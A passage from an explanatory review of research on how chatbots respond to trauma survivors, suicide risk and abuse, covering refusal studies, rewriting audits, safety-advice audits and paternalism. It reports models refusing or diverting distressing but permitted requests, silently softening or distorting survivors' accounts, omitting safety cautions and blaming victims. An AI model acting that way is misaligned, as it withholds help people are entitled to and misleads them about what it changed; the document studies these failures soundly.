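A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing a request. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one by one, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and stressful events such as trauma. The therapists then assessed all 829 replies.

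The replies almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking. The model was about one-sixth as likely to do so at the seventh disclosure as at the first. Therapists are taught to keep inviting clients to talk, because asking about suicide does not plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. The model acknowledged the risk more often as disclosures accumulated, so it had not simply lost track of the conversation. The study covered one model and only five of the possible orders of disclosure, and it did not measure how real people in distress would react.

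A comparison of eight models suggests that some now refuse outright much less often. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave the models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm, and counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage or offered only a referral or generic remarks. Across three sets of posts, Phi-4-mini refused 21–28% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 10–19% and GPT-4o-mini 3–7%. The other five, including the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates mostly close to zero.

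Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the two models Zhu and colleagues tested. Its much lower refusal rate here suggests that refusals depend on the material and the task as well as the model. A post about wanting to die may contain no graphic violence, slurs or sex, while an interview about a shooting may contain all three. The low rates for newer models are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that those models would process a detailed account of a rape.

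One model gave more faulty replies when it refused less often. Goel and colleagues used an automated judge to check replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information. When they told the models which signs of suicide risk each Reddit post contained, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A model can also distort a survivor's account when it responds.

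Instructions on how to respond worked better. Clinicians on the team wrote a protocol for the models to acknowledge the disclosure, check for immediate danger and help the person find support. With both the protocol and the risk labels, 1.9–3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, compared with 18–64% without either. The protocol covered much of what the judge was checking, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, it reduced refusals in the models that refused most, without requiring them to answer requests for dangerous information.

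### How people experience a refusal

Much of what researchers know about how users experience refusals comes from a small study of people who use chatbots for mental health support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused while seeking support. The researchers did not select participants for being trauma survivors, although one user had begun having very personal conversations with ChatGPT after a parent's accidental death.

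The researchers divide the experience into five stages, beginning before the refusal itself.

| Stage | What users described | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Some had come to see the chatbot as a friend, or assumed it knew everything | An early explanation of what it can and can't do |
| Trigger | A man who mentioned tolerating alcohol less well with age was told to see a doctor | A question about what the user meant |
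| Wording | Flat refusals felt shaming, and diversions felt distant | Wording that blames the system's limits, not the user |
| Referral | Advice was obvious, impractical or frightening | A choice of services that suit the person |
| Aftermath | Some accepted the refusal, while others felt nobody could help or tried another chatbot | Follow-up and a way to continue |

One user came to prefer flat refusals to diversions because refusals made it clear that something had set off a safety rule. Softened text has a similar problem to diversions, since readers may not realize that anything is missing. Referrals also caused problems. One user was afraid that calling a crisis line could bring the police to the door, and the man who had mentioned alcohol found the advice to see a doctor "infantilizing".

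The survey results were less negative than the interviews. Users rated examples of refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both close to the midpoint of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news or on Reddit, which should have made the ratings lower. Participants also expected refusals to do more good in the long term than in the short term. One user who had been angry when ChatGPT suggested getting help later decided it had been right, but he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center.

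Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that sudden refusals cause a distinct kind of injury, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It occurs when a safety rule cuts off an emotional conversation and leaves the user feeling rejected, ashamed or abandoned. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the attempt to protect the user. Ni and Yang compare it to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which violates professional ethics.

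The idea is plausible, especially for survivors who have been told before not to talk about what happened to them. But the article is a viewpoint, and its main illustration is one anonymized social media post. The user had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning about trauma and self-harm interrupted the conversation. A single post can't show how common such reactions are, how long they last or whether trauma survivors are more likely to have them. To answer these questions, a study would need to follow users after refusals and compare them with people who received a fuller answer.

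The wording of refusals has changed in ways that may affect these reactions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on 200 harmful requests. OpenAI and Anthropic models apologized in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or wrong, while 6% cited the company's rules.

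The models' refusals were gentler for suicide and self-harm than for other subjects, but about 40% of the suicide and self-harm refusals still presented the request as wrong. The study used requests chosen for being harmful, so it doesn't show how often newer models refuse survivors. It suggests, though, that if a model misclassifies a survivor's account as a harmful request, the survivor may well get a moral judgment instead of an apology.

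### When a chatbot should refuse

AI systems should still refuse to give instructions for a lethal method to someone who has just described a suicidal crisis, and developers' published rules forbid giving them. The professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported sending people in crisis to human help, because no one can predict how a chatbot will reply or how a distressed person will take it. One acknowledged that getting only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them".

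Companies also face legal pressure. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes lawsuits alleging that companies including Google and OpenAI design chatbots that lead users to self-harm. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard replies that protect the company better than the user.

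A referral doesn't have to end the conversation, though. In April 2026, Google gave Gemini a one-touch link to crisis lines that stays visible during a conversation, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026). Someone who isn't ready to call can keep writing and still find the number later. Google made the change a month after the family of a man who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with Gemini. The change does not show whether more people will call.

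Ni and Yang propose replacing abrupt refusals with a longer process. The chatbot would explain its limits at the start, acknowledge the user's distress when a rule applies, take responsibility for the restriction and offer two to four safe ways to continue. They have not tested this process, and its useful parts can be much shorter. Some of their sample wording also risks encouraging the kind of attachment that makes a refusal hurt. A phrase like "safe for both of us" suggests that the chatbot could be harmed too, and might lead users to mistake it for a human, as many did with Chayn's Little Window.

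Suppose a user is writing a police statement about a rape with a chatbot's help, then says they want to die and asks how many of their tablets would kill them. The chatbot should not tell them how many. It can reply, "I won't help with an overdose, but I do want to help you stay safe. Have you taken anything, or are you about to?" The same message should give an emergency number and a crisis line, and suggest moving the tablets out of reach or asking someone nearby to stay. The statement can wait until the immediate danger has passed, but the chatbot has no reason to refuse to finish it. If the user had asked only for help with the statement, the chatbot would have had no reason to refuse anything, however graphic the account was.

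## Audits of how language models retell violence and answer survivors

Even when a chatbot agrees to summarize a survivor's testimony or tidy up a statement, it may make the account milder without being asked to. Audits of the advice chatbots give survivors have found that many answers leave out needed warnings about what an abuser may do next.

### Summaries of Holocaust testimony

Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarize five testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut. He published the results in *Rethinking History* in September 2025. One survivor, Luisa D., was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. According to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories*, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips to relieve her extreme thirst, a detail that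 ChatGPT's summary left out.

Another survivor, Samuel W., remembered a German officer praising him for taking 25 lashes in a concentration camp without groaning. ScienceBlog reports that ChatGPT could process the facts of his account but missed its psychological complexity. Students in Burzlaff's course liked how efficiently ChatGPT sorted testimonies into themes such as "childhood in hiding".

A close reading like this can find omissions that an automatic score would miss, because a summary that leaves out the cut finger could still have every date and place right. But five testimonies are too few to show how often such omissions happen, and any summary leaves out most of a testimony. To tell whether the omissions come from ChatGPT or from summarizing itself, a study would need human-written summaries of the same length for comparison. It would also need several ChatGPT summaries of each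 testimony, because the wording changes each time.

It is also unclear whether this omission was softening. The mother's act is more tender than violent, and a model avoiding violence would more likely have dropped the lashes. ChatGPT may have left out her act because it didn't fit a common theme. In Scimex's *AI risks overwriting history*, Burzlaff calls Holocaust testimony a "litmus test" and predicts that AI will distort subtler histories too. That prediction is more likely to hold if ChatGPT favors common themes than if it is especially cautious about atrocities.

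Holden describes a tool that more consistently made accounts seem milder. Sachiko Kita, of the Institute of Trauma Recovery in Japan, built it to classify how far survivors had recovered and tested it on interviews with 17 Japanese survivors. It rarely agreed with trained interviewers and tended to classify struggling survivors as hopeful. One hopeful sentence at the end could outweigh repeated descriptions of painful experiences. The test was small and covered one custom tool, but a support service that used such a tool to decide whom to call first could overlook the people who most needed a call.

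### Rewriting without a request to soften

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, directly measured how GPT-4o-mini softens language when the prompt doesn't ask it to. They collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, obscenities or slang, and asked the model to paraphrase each one three times. It openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3%), so counting refusals would have missed nearly all of the changes.

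Ten language experts then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. They used four levels: formal (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). For originals at level *c*, the average shift is

Δ*c* = mean(paraphrase's level − *c*)

The shift was −0.87 for derogatory sentences and −1.7 for taboo ones, so the output for a typical taboo sentence was only slightly stronger than informal. Chance would cause some of this drop, because a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But formal sentences, which can only move up, rose by just 0.16, so chance probably explains little of the drop.

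In one of the study's examples, the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual". Survivors often have to repeat what an attacker said, and the same change in a police statement could remove evidence of a hate crime. The model dates from 2024, and the study's sentences were not accounts of violence.

Newer models also change how people tell their own stories. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 personal narratives, which averaged 244 words and came from sources such as oral histories and Reddit. Each model rewrote every story three times, once to improve it, once to improve it while keeping the author's voice, and once with just an instruction to rewrite it. Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 measures of style.

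All three models shifted all 13 measures in the same direction. First-person pronouns and contractions became rarer, and words became longer and more varied. The average effect was between 0.60 and 1.45 standard deviations, depending on the model. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but didn't reverse them. This request did more to stop them from adding flourishes than to preserve the plain features they tended to remove.

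The narrators also became more distant from events. The rewrites used fewer words to move the action forward and more to look back on it, and they replaced some explicit reasons with abstractions. For example, "I didn't scream because he had his hand over my mouth" could become "Unable to call out, I felt completely powerless." That might be acceptable in a memoir, but a police statement needs to include the hand over the mouth.

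Van Nuenen found that the rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals, with average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But as with the rewritten medical answers, a rewrite can score high even if it loses one decisive fact. The stories were also not specifically about trauma, and a model might handle an account of an assault more carefully, or soften it more.

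Language models can make text more emotional when they revise it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using feedback from a human expert. The models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language.

A rewrite can use more emotional language and still be less vivid. One student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5-mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber", which leaves out the woman. A program that counted emotional words could therefore rate a rewritten testimony as stronger than the original even if the rewrite left out the people.

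Narrow instructions didn't prevent changes of meaning either. Another student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. A survivor who wants help with spelling would do better to ask for a list of corrections than a corrected copy, because they can then reject any change that alters what happened.

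### Advice on abuse through phones and accounts

In technology-facilitated abuse, a partner or former partner uses phones, shared accounts or trackers to watch, harass or control someone. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected 193 questions about this abuse from research interviews, Reddit and Quora. Of these, 139 came from or represented people seeking help, and the rest looked like questions from would-be abusers.

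The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Experts checked GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions from people seeking help and 43 answers from each of the other three, 268 answers in total.

They found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, though the paper's introduction puts the figure at 81%. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The bad advice included recommending a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on a phone.

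The most common safety problems were omissions. The experts noted 88 cases in which an answer should have warned the survivor not to alert the abuser before collecting evidence. In another 80, the answer should have explained that a change, such as cutting off the abuser's access, could make the abuse worse.

The ranking of the chatbots is less reliable than the overall result because the prompts differed. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude to prioritize the user's safety. Ruth and Aimee normally begin with questions, which the researchers skipped by stating that the user was currently safe and that guidance would "not put me at risk". This may have discouraged the cautions the experts were looking for and kept the two chatbots from learning more about the situation. GPT-4o's 54% is more worrying because the model left out cautions even when told to put safety first. None of the four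 was a reasoning model, and newer systems may do better.

Survivors found the answers more useful than the experts did. The researchers asked 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse to rate 570 answers on how confident they would feel following the advice and how hard it would be to follow. Aimee's answers received the highest average confidence rating, although its lead over GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance. Survivors also rated the 22 answers that experts considered perfect about the same as the others, possibly because a missing caution is hard to notice.

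Many survivors did think of the danger themselves, and fear of retaliation came up 72 times in their comments. When GPT-4o suggested getting a separate phone plan, one participant pointed out that a spouse who paid the bills would want to know why.

Survivors also disliked long answers. They described answers as overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth. Ruth began its answers with a standard preamble that recommended private browsing, explained how to close the chat quickly, stated that Ruth was an AI and invited the user to donate. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this preamble contributed to the complaints, but they didn't test Ruth without it. They propose replacing it with safety warnings within the answer, tailored to the question, an approach they also haven't tested.

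### Warnings about the text and warnings about the world

Ruth's preamble and the missing cautions concern danger outside the conversation. Experiments on content warnings provide little evidence about such safety cautions, because content warnings are about material that may upset people when they read it, not advice that may get them hurt if they act on it. A safety caution has worked if it leads someone to choose a safer time to change a password, even if they are just as frightened as before. Some anxiety may be appropriate, because the danger is real.

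Suppose a user asks how to remove a tracking app that her husband put on her phone. "This answer discusses abuse, which some readers may find upsetting" would tell her nothing new. She needs something like this before the instructions:

"He may notice when the app stops working, and some abusers become more violent when they lose access. Removing the app could also destroy evidence. If you can, it would be safer to use a device he has never had access to and talk to a domestic violence advocate before you change anything."

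A chatbot meant to sound gentle might cut the sentence about violence because it is the most frightening one, or reduce it to "he may be upset". That would be more dangerous than softening a history lesson. The audit didn't test whether a reassuring tone caused the missing cautions, and the models may have lacked enough information about abuse. But a developer who asks for calmer answers should check that the cautions are still there.

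Judging an answer's cautions separately from its kindness is hard. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three coders trained in victim advocacy scored 250 chatbot answers for five qualities, including empathy, respect for the user's choices and guidance on risk. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.63 for empathy but only 0.36 for respect for choices and 0.27 for risk guidance. The risk guidance figure probably understates their agreement, because this measure can be low when most answers get the same label, and a different measure gave 0.71. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, which isn't possible in an audit with only one expert.

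### Coercive control in nine languages

Coercive control is a pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that gradually takes away a partner's freedom. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, June 2026) tested how chatbots respond when the victim has accepted the abuser's view. In its scenario, a woman's boyfriend wants to track her location, and she asks for help writing a letter apologizing for refusing, agreeing to the tracking and taking all the blame.

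The researchers wrote eight versions of the request, varying the boyfriend's reason and how distressed he was, and translated them into nine languages. They sent each translation seven times to each of seven models and collected 3,528 replies. They recorded whether the model declined to write the letter, and whether it named the situation as control, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to privacy.

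GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined every time in every language and usually did the other three things. Replies varied widely for the other five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the French model Mistral Medium 3.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last two columns of the table cover only these five.

| Language | Declined the letter (all seven models) | Declined the letter (five models) | Named the control when the boyfriend's reason was a past betrayal (five models) |
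|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 83% | 76% | 60% |
| English | 79% | 70% | 54% |
| Catalan | 72% | 61% | 79% |
| Russian | 68% | 55% | 86% |
| French | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Arabic | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Spanish | 62% | 47% | 67% |
| Hindi | 54% | 36% | 40% |
| Chinese | 43% | 20% | 63% |

Only the Chinese and Hindi rates were reliably lower than the English rate. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the pattern, since models have far more Chinese to learn from than Catalan. The developer's language may matter more. DeepSeek declined 84% of the time in English but 2% in Chinese, and Qwen declined 96% of the time in English but 25% in Chinese. Chang and colleagues can't tell whether these models defer more in their developers' language or whether the companies did less safety training in it.

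The boyfriend's excuse also affected the replies in Hindi. The five models identified his behavior as controlling 83% of the time when he said he wanted to protect her, but only 40% when he said a former girlfriend had cheated on him. In English, the excuse made no reliable difference.

Refusing to write the apology letter may not always protect the woman. Apologizing could be the safest way for her to get through the evening, and refusing to be tracked could provoke the same retaliation as removing an app. The scoring had no item for warning her about this risk, so a reply that told her to stop sharing her location immediately could have received full marks. The researchers answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that affirming her autonomy gives her more choices, including the choice to reject their view. That is a good defense of telling her the tracking is a form of control, but a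 weaker defense of refusing to write the letter. The researchers did not formally consult survivors.

A reply could challenge the self-blame and still help her: "You did nothing wrong by wanting privacy, and using guilt to get your location is a form of control. Are you afraid of what he'll do if you say no? If so, I can help you write a short message that keeps things calm without taking the blame." If the short message agreed to the tracking, Chang and colleagues would probably have counted the reply as a partial failure, because they marked down refusals that offered a gentler way to give in.

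### Blame and referrals

*Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), by Peleg-Koriat and colleagues, tested chatbots for rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or blame the victim for it. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, the researchers gave Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten scenarios in which someone shared intimate images without consent. They varied details such as the length of the relationship and how much of the body the images showed.

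All four models held the person who shared the images mainly responsible. Grok 3's answers agreed most with the myths, especially in more complex scenarios, and Gemini's agreed least. Claude often avoided answering when the images were more revealing. The summary doesn't give rates, and ten scenarios are too few for a firm ranking. But the results show why low victim-blaming shouldn't count as success by itself, since a model can avoid blaming anyone by not answering, which doesn't help.

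Companion chatbots, which play a character or friend, did much worse than general assistants in a test with simulated teenagers. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companions with 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three conversations with each, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

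| Rating | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Fully empathetic | 93% | 42% |
| Recognized the need for further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

In the assault scenario, one chatbot told the teenager, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention," according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. The study doesn't give separate rates for this scenario, though ratings were similar across all three scenarios. It also didn't compare the chatbots with clinicians. The conversations took place by mid-2025.

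General assistants responded with empathy more often than they referred the teenager to a resource. As with the advice on phones and accounts, a reply can sound supportive without including practical help.

### A planned benchmark for answers to survivors

These audits use different questions and scoring rules, so their rates can't be combined into a ranking. A benchmark, or standard test that researchers can repeat as models change, would make comparison easier. In June 2026, Holden reported that no validated benchmark existed for answers to survivors of sexual violence, and that Our Wave was in the early stages of designing one.

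The charity is considering testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It wants to measure how they respond to crises, whether they treat survivors with equal care regardless of their background or the kind of harm, and how they respond to people who haven't yet named what happened to them. The proposed scoring includes accuracy, safety and trauma-informed language, and survivors would review the answers.

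Survivors can recognize when a reply is humiliating or too long to read in a crisis, problems a technical expert may miss. But in the study of technology-facilitated abuse, survivors felt most confident about the chatbot whose answers experts most often rated unsafe. The benchmark will therefore also need reviewers who can notice when a reply omits a necessary warning. It should report these reviewers' safety ratings separately, so that a high score for kindness can't offset a low score for safety.

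## Choosing for users whose history is unknown

Even when a chatbot gives every necessary safety caution, someone has to decide how much painful detail to include for a user whose past is usually unknown. The developer could try to detect survivors and treat them differently, give everyone the same kind of answer, or let users decide. Philosophers have long argued about when it is acceptable to make such a decision for someone else. They were mostly thinking of doctors, parents and governments, but their distinctions apply fairly well to chatbots.

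### What counts as paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will be good for the person. Interference includes lying and withholding information the person has a right to have. In one of the entry's examples, a man drowns after his car goes off a bridge, and a doctor tells the man's wife that he died instantly.

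When a chatbot softens an answer to spare a user and doesn't tell them, it treats them much as that doctor treats the widow. The user can't object to the softening because they don't know about it. An open refusal overrides the user's choice, but the user knows it has happened.

Whether a refusal interferes with anyone's liberty is debatable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who doesn't trust one of his children with money and leaves that child's share in a sibling's hands. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is unclear whether the father has interfered with anything. Similarly, a user has no claim on one company's chatbot and can look for the answer elsewhere. But a user who doesn't know that an answer is incomplete has no reason to look, so in this respect hidden softening is worse than an open refusal, even though the refusal gives the user less. The comparison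 changes when people have nowhere else to turn, like those who were partway through an intake interview when Gemini stopped processing their accounts.

Whether these practices are paternalistic also depends on the company's motive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for its models, included the goal of protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. If a company adds a crisis number or a refusal to protect itself, it isn't acting for the user's good, so the practice isn't paternalism and needs a different defense.

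A content description tells readers what an answer contains without removing anything from it. A plain answer doesn't interfere with readers either, but it can surprise them. Asking readers how much detail they want lets them decide, but it adds a message to the conversation.

A vague warning is harder to classify. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of "nudges", counts warnings among them. Nudges steer people toward what is good for them by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. "Some readers may find this distressing" hints that the reader might prefer to stop but gives them little basis for deciding. In the studies of blurred pictures, people most often uncovered pictures behind screens that gave no information.

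Many philosophers who oppose paternalism accept a soft form of it. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes this as the view that paternalism can be justified only when someone has not chosen "in a substantially voluntary way". In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, while a hard paternalist might still stop him.

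In the bridge example, the man has to be stopped by force only because nobody can warn him. A chatbot can nearly always tell the user in one line what is coming, so soft paternalism rarely justifies withholding anything.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes weak paternalists from strong ones. Weak paternalists interfere only when the means a person chooses would defeat that person's own ends, while strong paternalists also interfere when they think the ends are mistaken. A student who wants to understand a massacre would be worse off, by their own standards, with an account that leaves out the killing. Softening the account for the student's own good would therefore require strong paternalism, because it assumes that the student should not want to know.

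### The arithmetic of guessing

Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when what it detects is uncommon. This is a problem for developers who hope to use people's messages to identify who is likely to need gentler treatment, and so avoid bothering everyone else.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 3.9% of them have had PTSD at some point, the worldwide figure from the Pan American Health Organization. Suppose also that a detector flags 80% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, two rates invented for illustration. The detector would flag 31 of the 39 people who have had PTSD and miss 8. It would also flag 96 of the other 961, so about three-quarters of the people it flags would never have had PTSD.

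In general, if *p* is the share of users with PTSD, *s* the share of them the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table varies the assumptions, using the rates of 8% for the United States and 20.9% for younger American survivors of assaultive violence. The last row uses a false-alarm rate estimated from a real test.

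| Group of 1,000 | With PTSD | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 10% false alarms | 39 | 31 | 8 | 96 | About 1 in 4 |
| US population, 10% false alarms | 80 | 64 | 16 | 92 | About 2 in 5 |
| Survivors of assaultive violence, 10% false alarms | 209 | 167 | 42 | 79 | About 2 in 3 |
| World population, 45% false alarms | 39 | 31 | 8 | 432 | About 1 in 15 |

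The detector performs best among survivors of violence, but it adds least for them because a question such as how to report an assault already shows that the reply needs care.

### What language models can tell from an interview

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on transcripts of interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center. Each person had also filled in a standard questionnaire about PTSD symptoms, and the models estimated their scores from the transcripts.

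GPT-5 was the most accurate single model. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at roughly 0.44 to 0.52, depending on the prompt. On a subset of 187 interviews, its correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for two expert human raters. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain their lower correlation. Much of what people report on a questionnaire may be hard to recognize in how they talk.

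Beating the experts is impressive, but it doesn't make the model a good detector. When the researchers compared GPT-5's estimates with diagnoses in health records, they got an AUC of 0.753. This means that a randomly chosen responder with a PTSD diagnosis had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without it about 75% of the time. If the estimates in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between the groups is

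*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.753) ≈ 0.97

A cutoff low enough to catch 80% of those with PTSD would then wrongly flag this share of the others:

*f* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − 0.97) ≈ 0.45

That is the 45% in the table. The hypothetical detector with 10% false alarms would need an AUC of about 0.93. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3% for even half of its flags to be right in the general population.

Newer models may be more accurate, since OpenAI's models improved with each generation in this study, and a chatbot that stores months of conversations has more information than one interview provides. But the models in the study had advantages that a chatbot may lack. The best prompts explained the symptoms or the setting, and the participants were answering interview questions, whereas a chatbot user might only type "what happened at Srebrenica". Kaliosis and colleagues caution that the results may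 not carry over to other kinds of conversation or trauma. They propose using the estimates to help clinicians screen and monitor patients, where a false alarm can lead to a proper assessment. There is no such check when a false alarm causes a chatbot to soften its answer to a history question.

Even a developer who knew every user's diagnosis would have no tested way of answering them differently. A diagnosis doesn't show which subject, sound or smell a person finds upsetting, and warnings didn't reduce distress in people with probable PTSD either.

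### What an inference can expose

A guess about someone's mental health is sensitive even when it is wrong. Participants in the interview study knew that researchers would look at their health, but someone who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter about a burglary hasn't asked for an assessment, and may have chosen the chatbot to avoid telling another person about it.

In the same study, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the cost of participants' mental healthcare about a year later (0.27), and the quarter of participants with the highest estimates accounted for about half of the total cost. After the researchers took participants' own questionnaire scores into account, the link remained but was weak (0.09). The researchers think the estimates could help direct care to people before their problems become chronic, but an insurer could also use them to avoid insuring the same people.

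Simpler leaks are possible too. If a couple shares an account and the chatbot has stored "probable trauma survivor" in its memory, an abusive husband might find the note. He might also notice that answers have become gentler since his wife started using it. Asking "Do you want the details or just the outline?" lets the user choose how much the next reply includes without creating a record of anyone's health.

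### Whether readers are owed a notice

Some people defend warnings without expecting them to calm anyone. In *Trigger Warnings Don't Work. We May Still Owe Each Other One*, a therapist and former hospital chaplain accepts the experimental results but thinks a warning can still be good manners. If someone talking about a friend's death is about to describe the body, the therapist considers it "very simply, courtesy" to ask first, "Do you want the full version?" The question may also give listeners who have practiced calming themselves a few seconds to slow their breathing or sit near the door, though the therapist admits that the research gives little support for this hope.

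The therapist objects to requiring warnings rather than leaving them as a courtesy, because a requirement makes the person telling a painful story responsible for everyone else's reaction to it. This objection is weaker for a chatbot, which has no loss of its own to talk about, so requiring it to give a warning doesn't interrupt anyone's grief. But the objection does apply to the chatbot's users. A professor in the essay tells trainee therapists that their clients won't give them trigger warnings, and survivors shouldn't have to tone down an account before a chatbot will help with it.

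When distressing content is unexpected, informed consent is a stronger reason for a warning than courtesy, because readers can't skip a rape scene they don't know is coming. This reason holds whether or not warnings make anyone feel better, so the experiments on distress don't count against it. But it justifies only warnings that tell readers what the content is, so it doesn't justify "This may be upsetting."

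A short description takes little time to read, which weakens the common objection that notices inconvenience many readers to help a few. If a 15-word line takes four seconds to read, 1,000 readers spend just over an hour on it in total. That seems worthwhile if it spares even one of them a panic attack, though whether it does is unknown. Stopping to ask how much detail the user wants is a greater inconvenience. Softening every answer for the sake of survivors would be what philosophers call "impure" paternalism, because it would restrict more people than it protects.

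Jones and colleagues object that notices portray survivors as fragile. This objection applies even more to detecting survivors, because the chatbot would single out the people it classified as vulnerable.

The most direct argument against any notice is that a competent adult who asks a question has already chosen to hear the answer. The encyclopedia describes one view that having one's decisions respected is part of a good life. If so, sparing people distress against their wishes may not leave them better off. Followers of Immanuel Kant often go further and hold that we must respect even an adult's mistaken decisions.

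This argument is convincing against refusals and hidden softening. It is weaker against a short notice describing the content, because a person who asks about a singer's life has chosen the subject but not necessarily an account of how she died. If the question is more specific, such as "How exactly did she die?", the person has chosen that account too, and a notice would only delay the answer.

### Children and people in crisis

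Mill thought that people who want to interfere with an adult's choices must justify doing so, while for a child the burden of proof falls on those who object to interference. If a user is known to be 12, a chatbot can reasonably leave out injuries it would describe to an adult, and mention a trusted adult or a helpline sooner.

Young users still need clear facts. A girl who asks whether what her uncle does to her is abuse needs to be told clearly that it is, and that it isn't her fault. Guessing users' ages from their messages will also produce errors. An adult wrongly treated as a child may be annoyed and get a less complete answer, while a child treated as an adult may read something they weren't ready for.

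One justification for interfering when someone is in crisis is that we might all agree to it in advance. We know that any of us could become depressed, so we might accept short-term interference to prevent suicide, at least until someone has found out whether we are ill and tried to help. This supports refusing to give a suicidal person a lethal dose. It doesn't support withholding a history lesson from someone who is merely sad, because a person can be upset and still able to decide.

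Some cases fall in between, as when a user writes, halfway through an account of a shooting, that they are shaking and can't stop reading. Their choice to continue may no longer be fully voluntary. The soft response is to pause, ask something like "I can stop here, or give you just the ending. Which would you prefer?", and do what they say.

### OpenAI's rules on judgment and memory

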